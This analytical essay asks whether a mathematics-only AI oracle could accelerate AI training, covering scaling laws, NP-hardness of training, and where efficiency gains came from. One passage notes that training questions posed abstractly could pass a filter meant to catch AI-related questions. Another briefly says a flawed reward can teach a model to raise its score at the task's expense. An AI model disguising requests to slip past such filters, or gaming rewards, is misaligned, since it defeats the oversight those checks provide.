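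1. With *D* tokens of training text, random error in the measured correlations is about 1/√*D*. A model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than that, so the longest distance over which it can learn anything useful is about *D*^(1/(2*b*)).
2. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining excess loss comes from the text beyond it.
3. Putting the distance into *n*^(−*γ*) shows that the excess loss falls as *D*^(−*γ*/(2*b*)).

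For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *γ* is 0.325 and *b* is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of small transformers trained from scratch. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

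But the result also weakens the argument that an oracle would need to see the text. A developer could measure *γ* and *b* and include them in an abstract question. An oracle that began as a language model would also already have detailed information about the statistics of language, which it could use to decide which mathematical assumptions were worth making.

Measuring the two numbers still takes experiments. The developer can get *b* by counting pairs of tokens, but counting is infeasible for *γ* because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore trained a series of language models and estimated *γ* from their losses. They tested the theory only where the useful distance was a few tens of tokens, while frontier models handle texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

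A more serious problem for replacing experiments is that the theory doesn't distinguish between good designs. Different transformers had the same exponent, and Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep networks may share it and differ only in the constant in front. They don't predict that constant, but at an exponent of 0.185, a design with half the constant needs 42 times less data to reach the same performance. The theory can explain why every transformer improves at about the same rate on a given text, but an engineer choosing between two transformers would still have to train both.

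Other theorists disagree about why the loss follows a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives it from the frequencies of words, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. It leaves the values of the exponents to later work. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) studies models trained on random walks through networks of points, and finds that the loss follows a power law even when the data have none built in. An oracle could make both accounts rigorous, but finding out which one explains real models requires measuring those models.

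The more worrying possibility is a learner outside the class that transformers belong to, with a larger exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues mention a hint of this from earlier work. On artificial data built like a simple grammar, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, needed less data than their theory predicts, while transformers matched the prediction. They caution that natural language may not behave the same way. An oracle could search for such learners on artificial grammars and prove how fast they improve. If one of them also worked on real text, the gain would grow with scale, as in the table of exponents above. Developers would have to train the candidates on real text to find out, but they would need to test only a few instead of hundreds.

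A reliable theory of the exponents would also reduce the number of experiments needed. Once *α* and *β* are known, the scaling law is linear in *E*, *A* and *B*, so three training runs with different model sizes and amounts of data are enough in principle to find them. Because results vary randomly between runs, the developer would need perhaps a few dozen, compared with the 400 that Hoffmann's team used. The developer would have to repeat these runs for each new architecture, because architectures differ in *A* and *B*.

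## Training problems written as mathematical questions

A developer could also skip the theory and ask the oracle for a finished set of weights. Training is a search for numbers that make a formula fit some data, and whether such numbers exist is a mathematical question, even if the data are photographs or emails.

### Asking for the weights

Take a small network with 1,000 weights of 4 bits each, so that every weight is a whole number from 0 to 15. The developer has 10,000 examples, each an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, all in the form of numbers. If *f* is the formula that the network computes, including its rounding, the question is:

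Are there whole numbers *w*₁, …, *w*₁₀₀₀ from 0 to 15 such that *f*(*w*, *x*) differs from *y* in at most *e* of these 10,000 examples?

Every symbol in the question has an exact mathematical meaning, but nothing shows what the numbers stand for, so the question could easily pass a filter meant to catch questions about AI.

If the oracle returns proofs, the natural proof of a "yes" is a list of 1,000 weights that work, followed by the arithmetic that confirms it. Another proof might not name the weights, for instance by showing that there are fewer bad settings than total settings. The developer can prevent this by asking for the weights.

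If the oracle answers only yes or no, the developer needs more questions. Finding the lowest possible *e* takes 14 of them, since each one can halve the range from 0 to 10,000. The developer then asks whether there is a good setting in which the first bit of the first weight is 0. If so, the developer fixes that bit at 0. If not, every good setting has a 1 there. The next question keeps the first bit and asks about the second. For the first weight, the exchange might go like this:

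| Is there a good setting whose first weight starts with | Answer | Bits known so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 |
| 00 | no | 01 |
| 010 | no | 011 |
| 0110 | yes | 0110 |

The first weight is 0110 in binary, or 6. Finding all 1,000 weights takes 4,000 questions, whereas trying every setting would take about 10¹²⁰⁴ attempts. Each question has to include the bits already fixed, because there may be several good settings, and combining bits from different ones could produce a bad network.

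The developer can check the weights by running the finished network on the examples, so they don't have to trust the oracle. A "no" is harder to prove than a "yes", since the proof may have to rule out an enormous number of settings. But the developer can ask about both values of each bit. At least one value must get a "yes", so 8,000 questions are enough even if the oracle can prove only its "yes" answers.

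The same method works in principle for the example run, whose model has 10¹¹ weights. At 16 bits each, that makes 1.6 trillion questions, which would take about 50 years at a thousand a second. However, the developer could ask them all at once, because each can be a precise question that doesn't depend on the answers to the others, such as "Is the fifth bit of the numerically smallest good setting a 1?" The questions would have to include all ten trillion tokens of the training text, so the oracle would then have the data that determine which model is best.

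### How hard the question is

A precise question can still be very hard to answer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one.

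The question about weights is in NP, because one can check a setting by running the network. Some problems in NP are NP-complete, which means a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training can be NP-complete even for a network with only two hidden units and one output unit.

The simplest version of their proof starts from a puzzle that is already known to be NP-complete. Given some people and a list of committees, can one divide the people into two teams so that no committee lies entirely within one team? The puzzle becomes training data for a network with one input per person:

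- If all the inputs are 0, the right answer is 1.
- If only one person's input is 1, the right answer is 0.
- If the inputs of a committee's members are 1 and the rest are 0, the right answer is 1.

Each hidden unit sums the weights of the inputs that are 1, adds a constant *b*, and switches on if the total is at least zero. The network outputs 1 if both hidden units are on.

Any weights that fit all the data give a valid division. Each person's own example has the answer 0, so at least one hidden unit is off for that example. The person goes in team 1 if the first unit is off, and in team 2 otherwise. No committee can be entirely in team 1. The all-zero example requires *b* to be at least zero, and if every member were in team 1, each member's weight in the first unit would be below −*b*. The committee's total would then be negative and the first unit would be off, although the right answer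 for a committee is 1. The same argument works for team 2.

Conversely, a valid division gives weights that fit. Each unit gets *b* = ½, a weight of −1 for everyone in its own team, and a large positive weight for everyone else. A fast way to train this network on any data would therefore give a fast way to solve the puzzle and every other problem in NP.

Questions about proofs are equally hard if they limit the proof's length. "Does this statement have a proof of at most *n* symbols?" is in NP, because a proof checker can verify any candidate. It is also NP-complete in any reasonable formal system, since one can prove a "yes" to any NP problem by writing out the solution and checking it line by line. The logician Kurt Gödel raised the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He wrote that a machine that could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps could replace mathematicians'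 thinking about yes-or-no questions. P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls the joke that anyone who proved P = NP would collect all seven million by using the result to solve the other six.

Without a limit on proof length, a provability oracle would be more powerful than any computer. If a program eventually stops, a list of its steps proves that it does, so if no proof exists, the program runs forever. An oracle that could always determine whether such a proof exists could therefore tell which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. A real oracle will have to leave some questions unanswered. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the October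 release.

### Finding the smallest circuit

If P equalled NP and someone had a fast general method for solving NP problems, a developer could find the smallest circuit of any design that fits the data, as well as weights for a given network. The question "Is there a circuit with at most *s* gates that gets all these examples right?" is in NP. The developer could lower *s* until the answer became "no", then work out the smallest working circuit bit by bit.

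The Occam argument gives a reason to expect such a circuit to work on new data. There are too few small circuits for one of them to fit a large amount of data by luck. Suppose that each example consists of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and one answer, and the developer allows at most 1,000 NAND gates. (A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1, and one can build any circuit from such gates.) Each gate takes its two inputs from fewer than 2,000 places, so there are at most 2,000²⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 15,200. Learning theory then guarantees that if a circuit of this size fits 1.5 million random examples, there is at most a 1% chance that it is wrong on more than 1% of new cases.

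This would be an extremely powerful learner because it assumes nothing about the form of the rule. A trained language model running on a chip is itself a circuit, so the smallest circuit that does equally well can't be larger and could be far smaller. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) lists the design and training of AI systems among the things a practical method for NP could transform. Fortnow thinks such a method would "optimize everything" and help cure diseases.

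The argument is weaker for language. The next token in a text is rarely certain, so no reasonable circuit would get every example right. The problem can be changed to minimizing the circuit's size plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions, which is still in NP. But the resulting circuit would be excellent at predicting text and would not necessarily solve problems well. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Two circuits of the same size can agree on all ordinary text and behave very differently on a question nobody has asked before.

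There may also be no small circuit for language, because language contains so many separate facts. If the smallest good circuit had 10¹¹ gates, the same calculation would require about 5 × 10¹⁴ examples, 50 times the number of tokens in the example run. A circuit trained on fewer examples might still do well, as neural networks do, but the Occam argument wouldn't explain why.

The method might also take a lot of computation. "Fast" here means only that the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length, *n*. With 10¹³ tokens, even a method that took *n*² steps would need 10²⁶ of them, about 17 times as many operations as the example run. Checking one setting of the weights on all the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and gradient descent finds its weights with only three times that many. A method for NP would be worth using only if it found a much better or smaller model,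 or needed much less text.

### Searching through every program

Theorists already have a method, Levin search, that is as fast as any other for such problems, apart from a constant factor. Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It runs all possible programs at once and checks their outputs. A program *ℓ* bits long gets 2^(−*ℓ*) of the computer's time, and the programming language is chosen so that these shares add up to at most 1. If some program of *ℓ* bits finds a solution in *t* steps, the search finds one in about 2^*ℓ* × *t* steps, plus the time for checking.

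For any given program, 2^*ℓ* doesn't change as the problem gets larger, so theorists treat it as a constant, but it is enormous. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps takes the search about a million steps. A 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, that also needs 1,000 steps would take a computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40 million years to find. For a one-kilobyte program, 2^*ℓ* is about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

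A non-constructive proof of P = NP might have little practical value. If P = NP, then Levin search, an algorithm known since 1973, already finds solutions to every NP problem in polynomial time whenever solutions exist. The proof would establish that Levin search is fast in this theoretical sense, but the algorithm would still be useless in practice.

Marcus Hutter's 2002 paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* removed the large factor. His algorithm starts with any correct but slow program for the problem. It spends part of its time searching all possible proofs for ones that show another program gives the same results within a stated time. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best proven time limit so far. For large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proven.

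The slow part is now the search for the proof, which happens only once but takes roughly 2^*ℓ* steps for a proof of *ℓ* bits. Even a proof of 1,000 bits, much shorter than most formal proofs, would take about 10³⁰¹ steps. A good mathematics-only oracle could supply the proof directly, and the developer could then run the faster program with little need for Hutter's algorithm. But this helps only if a provably faster program exists. NP-completeness is a strong reason to doubt that one exists for finding the best weights on arbitrary data, where the slow program tries every setting.

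Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, applies proof search to the machine's own code. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and the goal its designer set. A second program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. Once it finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can change any part of its code, including the proof search.

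The Gödel machine has the same trouble with long proofs, but its axioms are a bigger problem. Few improvements to real AI systems are provable. Amsel and colleagues could prove that their polynomials were the best for computing a polar factor, but not that using them would give a language model a lower loss, because the loss depends on the text. A Gödel machine would have to reject Polar Express until somebody gave it axioms about language strong enough to prove that the method lowers the loss. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a "Darwin Gödel Machine", a coding agent that rewrites its own code, but they replaced the proofs with tests on programming tasks.

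An oracle would be more useful to a developer who asked for a training program instead of weights. The developer could ask whether some program of at most 100 kilobytes turns a given text into a model with a loss of at most 1.93 within 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is half the compute of the example run. A "yes" would mean that at least a twofold efficiency gain was possible. The developer could then extract the program with 800,000 yes-or-no questions, whereas Levin search would need about 2 to the power of 800,000 steps. The program could also be reused on other text, and it would be too short to contain many memorized answers.

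That comparison, however, holds only if the oracle can answer. Checking one candidate means running it, which takes up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the oracle would need a way to find the right candidate without testing a vast number of them. The developer could ask about a tiny model instead, but the best program for that model might not be the best at full size.

### P versus NP at the end of 2026

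Even a superintelligent oracle is a computer program, and if P is not equal to NP, no program can solve NP-complete problems quickly in every case. An oracle might find good weights by recognizing a pattern in the data that people had missed, but some data would have no pattern that helped.

The problem is still open. AI systems have settled several related questions, but none of these results gives developers a faster way to train models. Theorists had long relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's October algorithm refuted both this hypothesis and its stronger form, SETH. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm does not improve on known methods for many other NP problems, because rewriting them as logical formulas adds too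 many variables.

For example, the network with 1,000 weights has 4,000 unknown bits. Writing its training question as a formula usually means adding a variable for every intermediate bit in the calculation, for every example. With 10,000 examples, about 1,000 multiplications per example and perhaps 50 gates per multiplication, the formula would have about 500 million variables. Ignoring constants, the new algorithm would take 2 to the power of several hundred million steps, so trying all 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ settings of the weights would be much faster.

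On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The determinant of a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, the permanent also has the same terms as the determinant, but all with plus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that a circuit using only addition and multiplication needs more steps to compute the permanent than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

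Ordinary computers may be much more powerful than such circuits, so Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) concludes that P versus NP remains far out of reach. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026), another leading theorist, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% before the VP ≠ VNP proofs and down from 97% before the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. He is more optimistic than Fortnow about a proof, and wrote a day later that he felt for the first time that one was "not far". A proof would be a historic result, but it wouldn't change how well any training method works.

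Settling for a nearly optimal answer doesn't always make a problem easier. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, guaranteeing even a slightly better result than a standard approximation method does is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). One such problem is dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any fixed percentage above that is NP-hard.

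### Ordinary data and encrypted data

All these results concern the worst case, which developers rarely encounter. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) notes that people now seldom come across an NP-complete problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one. Modern programs that solve logical formulas guess values, follow the consequences, and record a new rule whenever they reach a contradiction. They often handle formulas with millions of variables, and Fortnow is sure that OpenAI's algorithm will never beat them in practice.

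The team puzzle shows why real networks can avoid the worst case. Training is hard there because the network has only two hidden units. If every committee has at least two members, the network can instead have one hidden unit per person, with *b* = ½, a weight of −1 for that person and +1 for everyone else. Each unit is then off for its own person's example and on for all the others, so the network fits the data perfectly without anyone solving the puzzle. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a more powerful representation can make a hard training problem easier. Developers do much the same when they make a model larger. They also need only a low loss, not the lowest possible one.

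A larger network doesn't help with data that someone has deliberately made hard to learn. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that predicting the output of some small, shallow networks from examples is at least as hard as breaking RSA, a widely used encryption system. If RSA is secure, no fast learning method can succeed, whatever kind of model it uses, even though a small network fits the data perfectly.

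A more recent example resembles a simple statistics exercise. Someone picks a few hundred secret whole numbers. To make each example, they draw random numbers, multiply each by the matching secret number, add up the products and a small random error, and divide the total by 3,329. The example shows only the random numbers and the remainder. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover the secret numbers from such examples, though ordinary regression would find them almost at once if the examples gave the full totals. ML-KEM, a US cryptographic standard meant to withstand quantum computers, relies on a more structured version of this problem. A practical program for finding the smallest circuit would break ML-KEM.

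Confidence in such problems has fallen slightly. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on November 30 after its unreleased models helped to find it. In theory, it is the fastest known attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and a related standard, ML-DSA. At the sizes used in practice, it is far slower than older attacks, which are already far too slow to be practical. A panel of cryptographers estimated that it would need a number of operations with at least 302 digits. Five days before Anthropic published the algorithm, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had at least one major unpublished result in cryptography. He was much less sure what the result was, but it may have been this algorithm.

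Even a practical attack on one of these standards would probably exploit its particular algebra and be useless for training language models. Nobody designed human language to hide its rules, and children learn it from a tiny fraction of the text a model sees. The cryptographic results are therefore strong evidence against a method that learns everything, but only weak evidence against much better methods for learning language.

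## How much of AI progress comes from ideas an oracle could supply

Nobody can rule out a much better method for learning language, and the best guide to how much one might help is the record of past improvements. Some of these, such as an architecture, an optimizer or a rule for setting the starting weights, fit on a page of mathematics, so a mathematics-only oracle could in principle have supplied them. It could not have supplied more chips, cleaner web text, a repair to a cluster's networking code or the result of a training run. Researchers have recently tried to measure how much each kind of improvement contributed.

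### Better text and better models since 2019

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gains from better text separately from the gains from better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with changes to the optimizer, the activation functions, the starting weights and the way the model represents word order. The text ranges from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to much larger collections such as Ultra-FineWeb. The newer collections use more sophisticated filters, such as a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

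Pretraining loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han used a combined score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of better text made training 12.0 times more efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer who adopted both would have needed roughly 44 times less compute.

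A 3.7-fold gain over six years is about 24% a year. If an oracle had supplied all six years of model changes in 2019, a developer working at this scale would have gained about as much as from ten months of growth in training compute, at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI found for frontier models.

The figure of 12.0 for text is probably too high for the example run, which uses 600,000 times as much compute as these experiments. A large model has enough capacity to learn from both good and bad text, while in a small model the bad text crowds out the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who runs out has to repeat it many times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Frontier developers need a lot of text because they train some models on up to 100 times as much as the Chinchilla balance recommends, to get a smaller model that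 is cheaper to run.

The 3.7 figure for models, however, is probably too low. Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, gradients explode or vanish, and chips run out of memory. A training recipe that fails at 10²⁴ FLOP can look good at 10¹⁹. They say FlashAttention and better starting weights helped solve these problems. An oracle could have supplied much of the mathematics behind both, and a test on small models doesn't measure their full benefit.

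### The transformer and the Chinchilla correction

The choice of starting year also affects the result, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so starting there leaves out any gain from the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues started from 2012, with an LSTM as their baseline. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested well-known improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

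They could explain most of the rest by letting the gains vary with scale. The table shows their estimates for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assume for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Together | about 3,360 |

The change of balance is the move from a 2020 rule, which favoured large models trained on relatively little text, to the Chinchilla rule. On a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count twice as much as one, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain and the change of balance for most of the rest.

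These numbers depend on a long extrapolation from experiments in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A slightly different exponent for the LSTM would change the 352 considerably. Gundlach's team also didn't know which balance between parameters and text many developers had used. Still, the two changes made up most of the total even when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

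If Patel and Han's comparison had begun in 2017, before the transformer, they would probably have concluded that most progress came from models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is more than Patel and Han found for six years of better text with the same compute.

An oracle could have written down the transformer, since the formula is short and doesn't depend on English. But researchers at Google established its value in 2017 by training it to translate, and no theorem would have let them predict a 352-fold gain. At the smallest scale in Gundlach's experiments, all the tested improvements together, including the transformer, gave less than an eightfold gain. Some designs could even do worse than existing ones on small models but better on large ones. Developers might not use such a design for years after an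 oracle proposed it, because few would pay for a large test of something that had failed a small one.

Measured efficiency can also rise without any new ideas. By Gundlach's estimates, the efficiency gain of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because developers keep increasing their compute. The same models have a constant, roughly twofold gain over an ordinary transformer. Forecasters who assume efficiency will keep improving at its historical rate may therefore be counting a single idea, the 2017 transformer, repeatedly.

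Ideas about data may be the exception to the rule that an oracle can't improve the text. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2022 finding by Ben Sorscher and others that loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law, given the right measure of which examples to discard. An oracle could look for such a measure, but the developer would then have to compute it for billions of real documents. The differences found between public collections of web text have also been far smaller. In one comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older collections were within a factor of three of one another.

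### A tenfold gain from tens of changes

A more recent case comes from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's training recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $500,000. Its next run was ten times larger and produced a model that beat every available open base model on tests of predicting unseen text.

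These are the company's own measurements. Magic took some precautions against inflating its results, such as testing on private code and removing test documents that overlapped with its training text. But it wants a model for coding and AI research, and it deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news. On test papers, its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 120-fold in computer science, 48-fold in engineering, 29-fold in physics and 21-fold in mathematics. A better optimizer would probably help about equally in all four, so much of the difference is likely to come from the choice of training text.

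The company Magic began with a few big bets, but it credits its progress to the combined effect of tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Thirty changes that each gave an 8% gain would multiply to a tenfold gain if they didn't overlap. An oracle might suggest many such changes, each about as valuable as a good result from a small optimizer study. But Magic also found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones, and its attempts to scale up failed until it fixed bugs and made training stable. A list of thirty promising formulas would have saved the company some thought, but it would still have had to do most of the work of testing them on large models, fixing bugs and stabilizing training.

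### Gains after pretraining

All these figures concern pretraining, but much recent progress has come after pretraining. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic released in December, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902. Yet it scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their ECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

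Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason before they answer improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. An oracle could help here too, since the update rules in reinforcement learning are short formulas. It could also produce mathematics problems with proven answers, which are ideal practice tasks. But most of the effort goes into building environments, each of which combines a task with a way to grade attempts. Anthropic runs thousands of them, and a flaw in one reward can teach a model to increase its score at the expense of the task. Writing a good environment for repairing software or handling a customer's refund requires knowledge of software and customers.

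### The break in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining itself seems to have sped up in 2026. Cotra and Denain of METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, date the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss to February. Its size is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about the same percentage every year. Each year's improvement is therefore smaller than the last. For example, a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 is followed by a fall to 0.064. Something else must have changed for the decline to become several times faster.

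AI itself may be contributing to faster AI progress. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's figures, also includes a separate METR estimate that the general capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. METR's researchers think AI help with research is probably an important cause, though they can't rule out others.

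An OpenAI researcher who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said that a key insight came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another said that an algorithmic idea worked only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are the closest thing in the public record to an AI system supplying ideas for a frontier run. But Codex can work with a company's code, so the accounts don't show whether an oracle given only an abstract question would have supplied the same ideas.

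The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used chips it previously couldn't use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another large training run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but treats it as the default unless another explains the progress better.

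The published losses fit this account reasonably well. Loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year. A long delay followed by a rapid catch-up would produce a sharp break in the trend even if the underlying research had never sped up. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. It hadn't obviously slowed by November, when an unreleased model reached 0.732.

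Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. The losses may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer tends to cut text into longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the break would look sharper.

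Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points to dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, so training on more or better code could lower the loss without any new algorithm. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That would help show how much of the improvement comes from better methods and how much from bigger runs, which we need to know to judge the value of an oracle's ideas.

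METR has also tried to explain why broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 research note in which METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on what a model does with a long answer. If the hypothesis is correct, a large improvement in pretraining may add less to a finished model than the loss suggests.

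### Anthropic's curve

On December 4 Kaplan published the same kind of record for Anthropic, so we can check whether the break is specific to OpenAI. The values are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the changes are comparable. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from the values 机器之心 reports.

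| Period | Loss at start and end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2026 | 0.313 → 0.250 | 0.020 |
| April to November 2026, ending with an unreleased model | 0.250 → 0.225 | 0.043 |

机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026, and on these figures the rate roughly doubled. Even that somewhat overstates the acceleration, because the comparison starts with a released model and ends with an unreleased one, and companies usually have a model for some time before they release it. Anthropic's record shows far less than a sevenfold acceleration, which is some evidence for gw's explanation for OpenAI.

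Anthropic's statements about compute are better evidence that ideas matter. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less, including models that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability. Kaplan also thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

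Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A company can train its final model with relatively little compute because it has already used a great deal finding out how. So evidence that algorithms matter more than the size of the final run doesn't show that a company could have found those algorithms by reasoning alone.

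### The 2026 wave of mathematics

Meanwhile, AI systems have become extremely good at abstract subjects. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. The previous record was four in a whole year.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's Astra model solved ten problems whose main question had gone at least ten years without progress. They include a conjecture about groups of symmetries, limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, and the difficulty of a lattice problem related to cryptography. The tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. That figure excludes the problems the model failed to solve.

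Testing an idea for pretraining costs far more than the ten solutions. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 34,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is about $67,000, more than 30 times as much. A company with such an oracle could easily collect more ideas than it could afford to test.

The dates also rule out the possibility that the new theorems caused the break in pretraining. METR places the break in February. OpenAI announced its disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, one of the early results, in May. Binder's six months began around June, and the results on matrix multiplication and the exponential time hypothesis came in October and November, along with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Developers also have to choose a training method before a run begins, so the ideas behind the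 first models after the break must be older than the models.

Better pretraining probably led to the mathematical results, rather than the other way around. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat when loss fell to about 0.76.

Theorems from the wave could still have influenced later runs, but there is little sign of it. None of OpenAI's ten results is about optimization or learning theory. The clearest recent example of a theorem in training code is Polar Express, which came from human researchers in 2025. It took far less off the NanoGPT record than the retrieved hints, which needed no theorem. Hyperball, from 2026, also grew out of human analysis. AI companies keep their frontier recipes secret, so one of them may be using an AI-proved theorem without saying so, but it would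 have to be a different sort of theorem from the ones they have been announcing.

### Whether mathematics is the most direct route

OpenAI thinks pretraining could conceivably see a similar burst of breakthroughs as soon as 2027. According to overfeed.news, the company also expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at METR's rate of 0.156 a year, the unreleased model's loss would drop from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, or early in 2027.

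Pachocki has seen more of the evidence than outsiders have, and the mathematical results did arrive suddenly. But an open problem in mathematics has a precise statement and an easy way to check the answer. A proposal for better pretraining has neither, and its value may not be clear until someone trains a large model. A burst of discoveries is still possible because AI agents can run many small tests in parallel, but they would need access to code, data and chips, which a mathematics-only oracle doesn't have.

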